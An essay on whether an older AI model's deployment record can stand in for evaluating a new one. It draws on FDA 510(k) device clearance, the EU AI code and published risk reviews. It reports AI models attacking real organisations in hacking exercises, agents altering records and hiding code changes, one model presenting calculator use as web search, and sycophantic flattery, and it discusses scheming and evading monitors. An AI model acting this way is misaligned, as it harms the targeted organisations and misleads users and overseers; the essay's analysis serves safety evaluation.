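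Nothing in the 2026 incidents looks like patient scheming. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the hacking exercises and sometimes tried to stop. When the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway. The model behaved the same way in an apparently real setting as in an apparent simulation, which suggests that tests can help predict real behavior, though the behavior itself is not reassuring. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

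In simulations, AI agents have also acted in ways that would make a deployment record unreliable, which a mechanical part such as a valve can't do even when it fails. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human who was acting for them.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that developers should rule out harm from scheming before they release a model, because scheming could be very hard to detect afterwards. It proposes testing for two abilities a model would need to scheme: working out facts about its own deployment and reasoning its way around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully, whatever its goals. This method doesn't rely on the model's good conduct, but it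 works only while models lack these abilities, and developers are making them more capable every few months.

### One fault in every copy

The same set of numbers, called the model's "weights", produces every reply in a million conversations, whereas a million doses of a drug go into a million different bodies. Any fault in those weights is present from the first day everywhere they are used. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users reached them in two days. Similarly, a taxi firm might employ three drivers who ignore school buses, but a fault in Waymo's software affected some 3,000 cars.

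An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. A model that gives a million harmful replies over ten years might give about 270 every day, which doctors, police and the company could learn to deal with. Another might give all million in one weekend after a bad update, and until then it would have a better record than the first.

Exposure to faults that come with an update should be counted in updates, not conversations. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if all five had gone well over many billions of conversations, they would have been only five trials of whether an update introduces a serious fault. Five successes in five trials would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 45% of updates do so (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

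Shared weights also make repairs faster. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, while Los Angeles gives owners 25 years to strengthen a concrete building. This speed is an advantage over older technologies when people notice a fault quickly and it does limited damage in the meantime, but it doesn't help if the first failure is itself a disaster.

### Forecasting what a small test won't show

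A developer might test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who will send billions. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate which rare behaviors will appear at that larger scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

Some researchers estimate the probability that a model will misbehave on each test prompt, which may be tiny, instead of only recording whether it does. They either ask for many replies or calculate how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. They then look at the worst prompts and measure how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. A theory of extreme values, similar to the one engineers use for floods, suggests that the logarithm of this highest probability, which is negative, moves closer to zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

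Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −8 and −6, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, it would be −4.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, which is a chance of about 1 in 30,000.

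| Prompts | Power of ten | Chance for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −2.5 | 1 in 340 |

A tester who read one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues tried the method on behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. It could forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, and most of the forecasts for the worst prompt were right to within a factor of ten. Even forecasts this rough are far more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model than a test that finds no failures.

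Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) took a different approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One of their methods oversamples inputs that make a rare output more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. They tested this on small language models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In about 65,000 runs, ordinary sampling would usually produce none of the rarer outputs, and the new method gave clearly better estimates. Today's leading models are vastly larger, and nobody can check a forecast for them by running every input.

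Developers can also use old conversations to test a new model. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described removing identifying details from past conversations and having a new model write the next reply. Because the conversations come from real users, models are less likely to recognize that they are being tested. The method revealed GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as if it had searched for it. The method works less well for agents because a replayed conversation can't show how a real website or colleague would have responded to a new action.

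All these methods are reliable only if the future resembles the data they start from. A new group of attackers may write prompts unlike any in the sample. A model that misbehaves only when it detects a real opportunity would also make the extrapolation wrong, because its probability of misbehaving would jump rather than follow the trend. Similarly, no trend in the Ariane 5 routine's earlier flights pointed to the value at which it failed.

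### Which harms can a record bound?

A long record gives a useful bound on how likely a harm is if the situations that could cause it come up often, in many independent instances, and someone would recognise the harm when it happened. The table applies these conditions to the harms above and a few others.

| Harm | Relevant exposure | Who would notice | What a long clean record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
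| Injuries from a driverless car | Miles on similar roads | Victims, police, insurers | A low injury rate |
| Offensive or nonsensical replies | Conversations | Users | A low rate for that version |
| Flattery and unfair treatment | Conversations, compared across versions or groups | Only someone who measures it | Little without the comparison |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent | Tasks with access to real systems | Monitors, sometimes the victim | A low rate of the kinds that monitors recognise |
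| Slow harm, such as emotional dependence | People followed for years | Only someone who follows them | Almost nothing in the first years |
| A serious fault in an update | Updates | Depends on the fault | Very little after a handful |
| Misconduct saved for high stakes | Situations the model sees as high-stakes | Perhaps nobody in time | Almost nothing |

Some harms also happen where the company can't see them. If someone learns from a chatbot how to make a poison and kills a person with it a year later, perhaps nobody will connect the police record of the death to the transcript. The company can search its transcripts for dangerous replies, but it would have to guess how many led to harm.

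Even a well-measured record may not be enough when the harm is very large. If a chatbot has gone six months without giving working instructions for a biological weapon to someone able to use them, and monitors would have caught every such case, the 3/T bound still allows an average of three cases in the next six months of equal use.

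## Could an older model's record replace the evaluation of a new AI model?

An unreleased model has no deployment history, so its developer can cite only the record of an earlier model. The case for exempting the new model from evaluation therefore depends on whether that record applies to it.

Suppose an old model has gone three billion conversations without a certain kind of failure, which shows that it fails this way less than once in a billion conversations. The developer then trains a successor, and there is a 5% chance that the new training introduced a serious fault. If the old model had another ten billion conversations without failing, that 5% would not change, because the old model never went through the new training.

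Earlier releases are some evidence about the 5% figure, but each counts as a single trial, as each of GPT-4o's updates does. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one release in 20 introduces a serious fault, a developer would need 59 releases in a row without one, all trained in broadly similar ways.

The developer can also test the new model by giving both models the same 3,000 prompts. If the new model never does worse, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that new failures occur on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. That bound is a million times weaker than the old model's. To claim a lower rate, the developer needs a reason to believe that the two models are also alike on untested prompts.

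American regulators have used this kind of reasoning for half a century, letting most new medical devices onto the market by comparing them with older ones.

### Clearance by resemblance

Before 28 May 1976, American companies could sell most medical devices without federal review. On that day, a new law sorted devices into three classes by risk. A new device in the highest class would normally need "premarket approval", which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Congress let the thousands of devices already on sale stay on the market until the FDA had dealt with each type.

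A company that wanted to sell a near copy of an old device would have faced an approval process that the original's maker had escaped. Section 510(k) of the law offered a way round this. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and argues that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate. The FDA compares the two in stages:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
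2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must supply data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective.

Those data come mostly from laboratory tests, and only about one submission in ten includes a clinical study. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* that FDA staff spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a full approval.

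Because a cleared device can become a predicate, small differences can add up from one design to the next. Suppose that 3% of patients with an original implant need it replaced within five years, and that each new design fails 5% more often than the one before. The second design then fails in 3.15% of patients. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need to follow about 200,000 patients with each design. Nobody will run such a trial, so each design passes as equivalent to the previous one. After 15 redesigns the failure rate is 6.2%, more than twice the original. A trial comparing the last design with the original would need only about 650 patients in each group, but the rules don't require that comparison.

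### The ancestry of a hip

In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip from the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, without a clinical trial. The hip had a metal ball that turned inside a metal cup. DePuy had designed the cup for "resurfacing", an operation in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. For the ASR XL, DePuy combined the cup with a conventional stem. The FDA had never approved the resurfacing version.

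*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's predicates, and the predicates of those predicates, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The oldest included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, which still qualified as predicates even though surgeons had largely abandoned them because too many failed.

In many patients, the ASR's metal surfaces wore against each other and shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which damaged the surrounding muscle and bone. By 2007, Australia's national joint registry, which records nearly every hip replacement and repeat operation, was reporting unusually many repeat operations for the ASR. DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia in late 2009. It withdrew the hip from the rest of the world in August 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed another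 operation within five years, several times the rate for most hips. By then, surgeons had implanted ASR hips in about 93,000 people.

A clinical trial before release might not have prevented this. Many of the hips failed only after several years, so a two-year trial with a few hundred patients could have missed most of the problem. A registry that followed nearly every patient revealed it, but the United States had no national registry at the time. The FDA ended the exemption for metal-on-metal total hips only in 2016, when it required their makers to apply for full approval.

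### Did the other devices do any better?

One faulty hip implant doesn't show that a process clearing about 3,000 devices a year is unsound. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to assess the whole process. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that 510(k) clearance could not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, and that no adjustment would fix this. In many cases, nobody had ever assessed the safety of the original predicates. The institute's committee stressed that it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. It recommended designing a new process, but the FDA kept 510(k).

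In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied devices that had a class I recall, which the FDA uses when there is a reasonable chance of serious injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 44% had a predicate that had also had a class I recall. That was 6.4 times the share among matched devices without such a recall. Some of the gap may arise because complicated products such as ventilators are recalled more often in each generation, whatever their predicates. Matching the devices reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

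A voluntary recall doesn't normally disqualify a predicate. In 2023 the FDA proposed recommending, but not requiring, that companies choose predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems.

Defenders of 510(k) point to speed, cost and the overall record. In 2025 the standard 510(k) fee was about $24,000, compared with about $540,000 for full approval. Josh Makower and colleagues surveyed device companies in 2010 and put the average cost of bringing a product to market at $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through full approval. The survey had industry backing, and devices that need full approval are more complicated, so the process accounts for only part of the difference. Still, a slightly better catheter might never reach patients if its maker had to run a large trial first.

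The law professor Ralph Hall calculated that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to a class I recall, and that many of the recalls came from manufacturing problems, which a trial before release would not have revealed. This is good evidence that most cleared devices don't cause obvious disasters. But the figure counts a submission as a failure only if someone detected a problem and the FDA put the resulting recall in its most serious class. The FDA placed the ASR recall in class II, so even the best-known failure of the process doesn't count against the 99.5%.

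It probably helps that most devices change slowly and do one thing. A new bandage, for example, resembles the old one in nearly every way that matters. AI devices are less predictable, yet about 97% of those on the FDA's list also came through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices they studied had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. A program that measures an organ on a scan after a doctor outlines it may have the same intended use as one that finds the organ itself, but the two go wrong in different ways.

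Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Many of the 950 devices were so new that they could hardly have had a late recall yet, so the 43% overstates how early faults appear. Even so, a short clinical study would have had some chance of finding a fault that emerged in the first year of use.

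### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has a version of this idea for the most capable AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary. Every signatory must assess four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" on one of these risks, some duties become lighter.

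A model can qualify as a reference in two ways. Either its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office, or the model was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The second way is grandfathering, since a model released the day before publication qualifies with no assessment under the code and no record of use. In both cases, the developer must know the model's inner workings well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

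To count as similarly safe, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

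The developer must also leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know about either model.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators before release. After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model or to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model is similarly safe on every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to send the AI Office an update every six months or publish a summary of its report.

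The developer still has to carry out its own full assessment before release, justify to the AI Office its claim that the two models are similar, monitor the new model in use and report serious incidents. So the code lets an older model replace only part of a new model's evaluation, mostly the scrutiny by outsiders. I find that a curious choice, because outsiders would be most likely to notice that a developer had overestimated how similar its models are.

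The table compares the two systems.

| | 510(k) | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What the older product must have gone through | Nothing, if it was on sale before 28 May 1976; otherwise usually a comparison of its own | A full risk assessment, or nothing if it was on sale before July 2025 |
| Effect of a bad record | A voluntary recall usually leaves it usable | Reasonable doubts about its safety disqualify it |
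| Meaning of similarity | Same use, and at least as safe and effective | No new route to harm, no higher scores, no known difference that raises the risk |
| Whose product it can be | Anyone's | In practice the developer's own, or one it knows equally well |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which explains its decision to the AI Office |
| What the new product avoids | Full approval, and usually a clinical trial | Outside testing and some reporting |
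| If the older product loses its status | The newer one normally keeps its clearance | The developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped |

The European rules are stricter on most of these points. The limit on benchmark scores matters most because it excludes any model clearly more capable than its reference, so a developer can't use last year's model to lighten the evaluation of this year's best one. The date-based route should also matter less over time, since a new model that relies on it can't be much more capable than one from mid-2025. Under 510(k), by contrast, a predicate from 1975 could support a device that does far more than anyone imagined at the time.

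The code also gives a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of grounds for revising a model's risk report. Under 510(k), when a predicate device fails, nobody automatically re-examines the later devices whose clearance traces back to it.

The code is less clear about whether a similarly safe model could later serve as a reference itself, creating a chain of comparisons. It might, if its developer's lightened assessment counts as a "full" one. But another passage refers to the skipped work as part of the full process, which suggests that a lightened assessment doesn't count. If chains are possible, ten steps that each raise a capability by a "minor" 2% would raise it by 22% in total. Requiring every comparison to be made with a model that outsiders had tested would prevent this.

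### How a developer argues from its earlier models

Developers already use earlier models as evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They called the risk very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice for more dangerous models, for which its policy would require such an argument.

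METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the three general claims behind that conclusion: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks even when told to, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Besides tests, the evidence included the behaviour of models already in use and the similarity between Opus 4 and earlier generations.

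Anthropic extended the conclusion to future models within a stated scope. METR accepted this and agreed that the next model, Opus 4.1, fell within that scope. That judgement relied partly on unpublished details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR also saw an unpublished estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessors. It considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment and thought Anthropic had good commercial reasons for them. But outsiders have to trust that the models are similar, whereas the FDA publishes a summary of most 510(k) comparisons.

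METR also relied on experience with earlier models where the tests had a gap. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be pursuing bad aims "instinctively", without writing out any reasoning that monitors would notice, and that the tests in the report might not reveal this. It still considered this unlikely, because of experience with previous models and because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. This seems a reasonable use of an older record for a small update, because the record adds to a completed evaluation and the reviewers were told what had changed.

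By August 2026 the argument covered much stronger models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to doubt that these models have severe bad aims that show up in most situations and that nobody has discovered:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly make it somewhat unlikely.
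- The training that these models actually received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Tests of the models themselves make it unlikely.

Anthropic therefore gives the older models' record about as much weight as direct testing. It combines its four reasons into a conclusion of "very unlikely", which would be justified if the reasons were fairly independent. But they could fail together. If a new training method taught a model to conceal its aims, the older models' record would no longer apply, and the tests would still look reassuring. The report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which it lists as a limitation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's comparison of Model 2 with earlier models, alongside a larger jump between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that has recently seen one large jump has less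 reason to assume the next step will be small.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its models had become more capable in those six months, though the older models' record had not got worse.

### A reassurance that expires

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than any safety gained from safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the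 right to veto the review but made no redactions.

There is good reason to be calm about an AI model while its capabilities are limited. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would succeed if it acted on that aim. The risk of disaster is then 1 in 50,000. If a successor has the same 2% chance of a dangerous aim but a 1 in 5 chance of success, the risk is 1 in 250. That risk is 200 times higher, even though the two models may have behaved identically in every conversation so far.

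The weaker model's record is some evidence that its successor won't scheme carelessly, but only if the two models were trained similarly. A more capable successor might also be better at waiting for a good opportunity to scheme, so the argument from the older model's record is weakest for highly capable models, where evidence of safety matters most.

Claims about the limits of models' capabilities have already narrowed. In 2025 Anthropic could say that its best model was unreliable at long, complex tasks of any kind. The first claim in the August 2026 report is only that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert" capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things undetected.

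METR (2026) agreed in May that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR also considered what had happened since the model's release, including the lack of public reports that it had automated an important field. This is a good use of deployment history, because a company would have trouble hiding that it had automated a whole field of research. But this evidence didn't exist before the release, and it soon stopped applying to newer models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk from the July models was still low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

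### The trouble with evaluation

People look for a substitute for pre-release tests mostly because those tests are flawed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for the next few months.

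Tests can also go wrong in ordinary ways. The hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into real organisations were themselves evaluations. Anthropic says the same outside partner built the exercises that led to all four incidents.

A product can pass its developer's tests and then do badly in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This is a reason for caution about relying on a record of use, as well as on tests before release. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before independent researchers compared its alerts with patients' diagnoses and published the result in 2021.

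In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now argue for a broader set of defences. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely mainly on making each model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They regard alignment as only one part of the answer and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. Their new research organisation plans to measure specific benefits and harms as people adopt AI.

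On this view, more of the effort that now goes into testing models before release should go into studying their effects in use and building resilience. There are good reasons for this. A hospital that can spot an unusual infection quickly is safer whichever model helped to cause it, and a developer's tests can't show how a tool will change a profession over ten years. But Kapoor and colleagues don't propose to drop evaluation, and they plan to run frequent evaluations of their own on long, open-ended tasks. Resilience also takes years to build, and although it reduces the harm from a failure, it doesn't measure how likely a new model is to fail.

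Flaws in evaluation do not make an older model's record a better guide, because a developer has to test both models to show that they are similar. If training has taught the new model to do well on benchmarks, it may match the old model's scores and still behave differently elsewhere. Bad tests therefore weaken the claim of similarity as much as they weaken an evaluation of the new model.

### What could lighten an evaluation

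An older model's record can reasonably save some work in evaluating a new one, but only if somebody evaluated the older model properly and a clean record can put an upper bound on the risk of the harm in question. A clean record can do this for offensive replies but not for help with biological weapons.

The developer also has to know the conditions under which the older model was used. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months from May 2025. Counting those chats as experience with the filters would have been a mistake, and it would have affected every later model judged by that record.

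For an older model's record to justify lighter evaluation of a new one, the change between them must be small, and the developer must check this by testing the new model. New tools, new users or more freedom to act can matter as much as new training. Ariane 5 failed with software that had worked on Ariane 4. The developer should also compare each new model with the last fully evaluated one, so that small differences can't add up unnoticed. If the older model turns out to be faulty, the new one should no longer qualify for lighter evaluation.

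Since 2022, US law has let makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes along with the original application. The plan describes each intended change, such as retraining on scans from a new type of machine, and the tests that the updated version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, but it must still test every update and can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

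An AI developer could do something similar with a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already evaluated. It could skip some of the broad testing of everyday conversation and concentrate on behavior that compression might have damaged, such as refusing dangerous requests. For a much more capable successor that can work unsupervised for days, the older model's record would save very little testing, because the older model never encountered the situations that cause concern.

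An older model's record could fully replace the evaluation of a new model only if the two behaved identically. That can happen when a company moves the same weights to a different data centre, or sells them under another name, with the same safeguards, tools and users. A proof that a faster program always gives the same outputs as the old one would also be enough.

When the possible harms are mild and the developer can quickly undo them, it may also be sensible to test less beforehand and learn from a small release, as long as somebody measures the right things. The evidence then comes from the new model's own behaviour, with its first users acting as testers.
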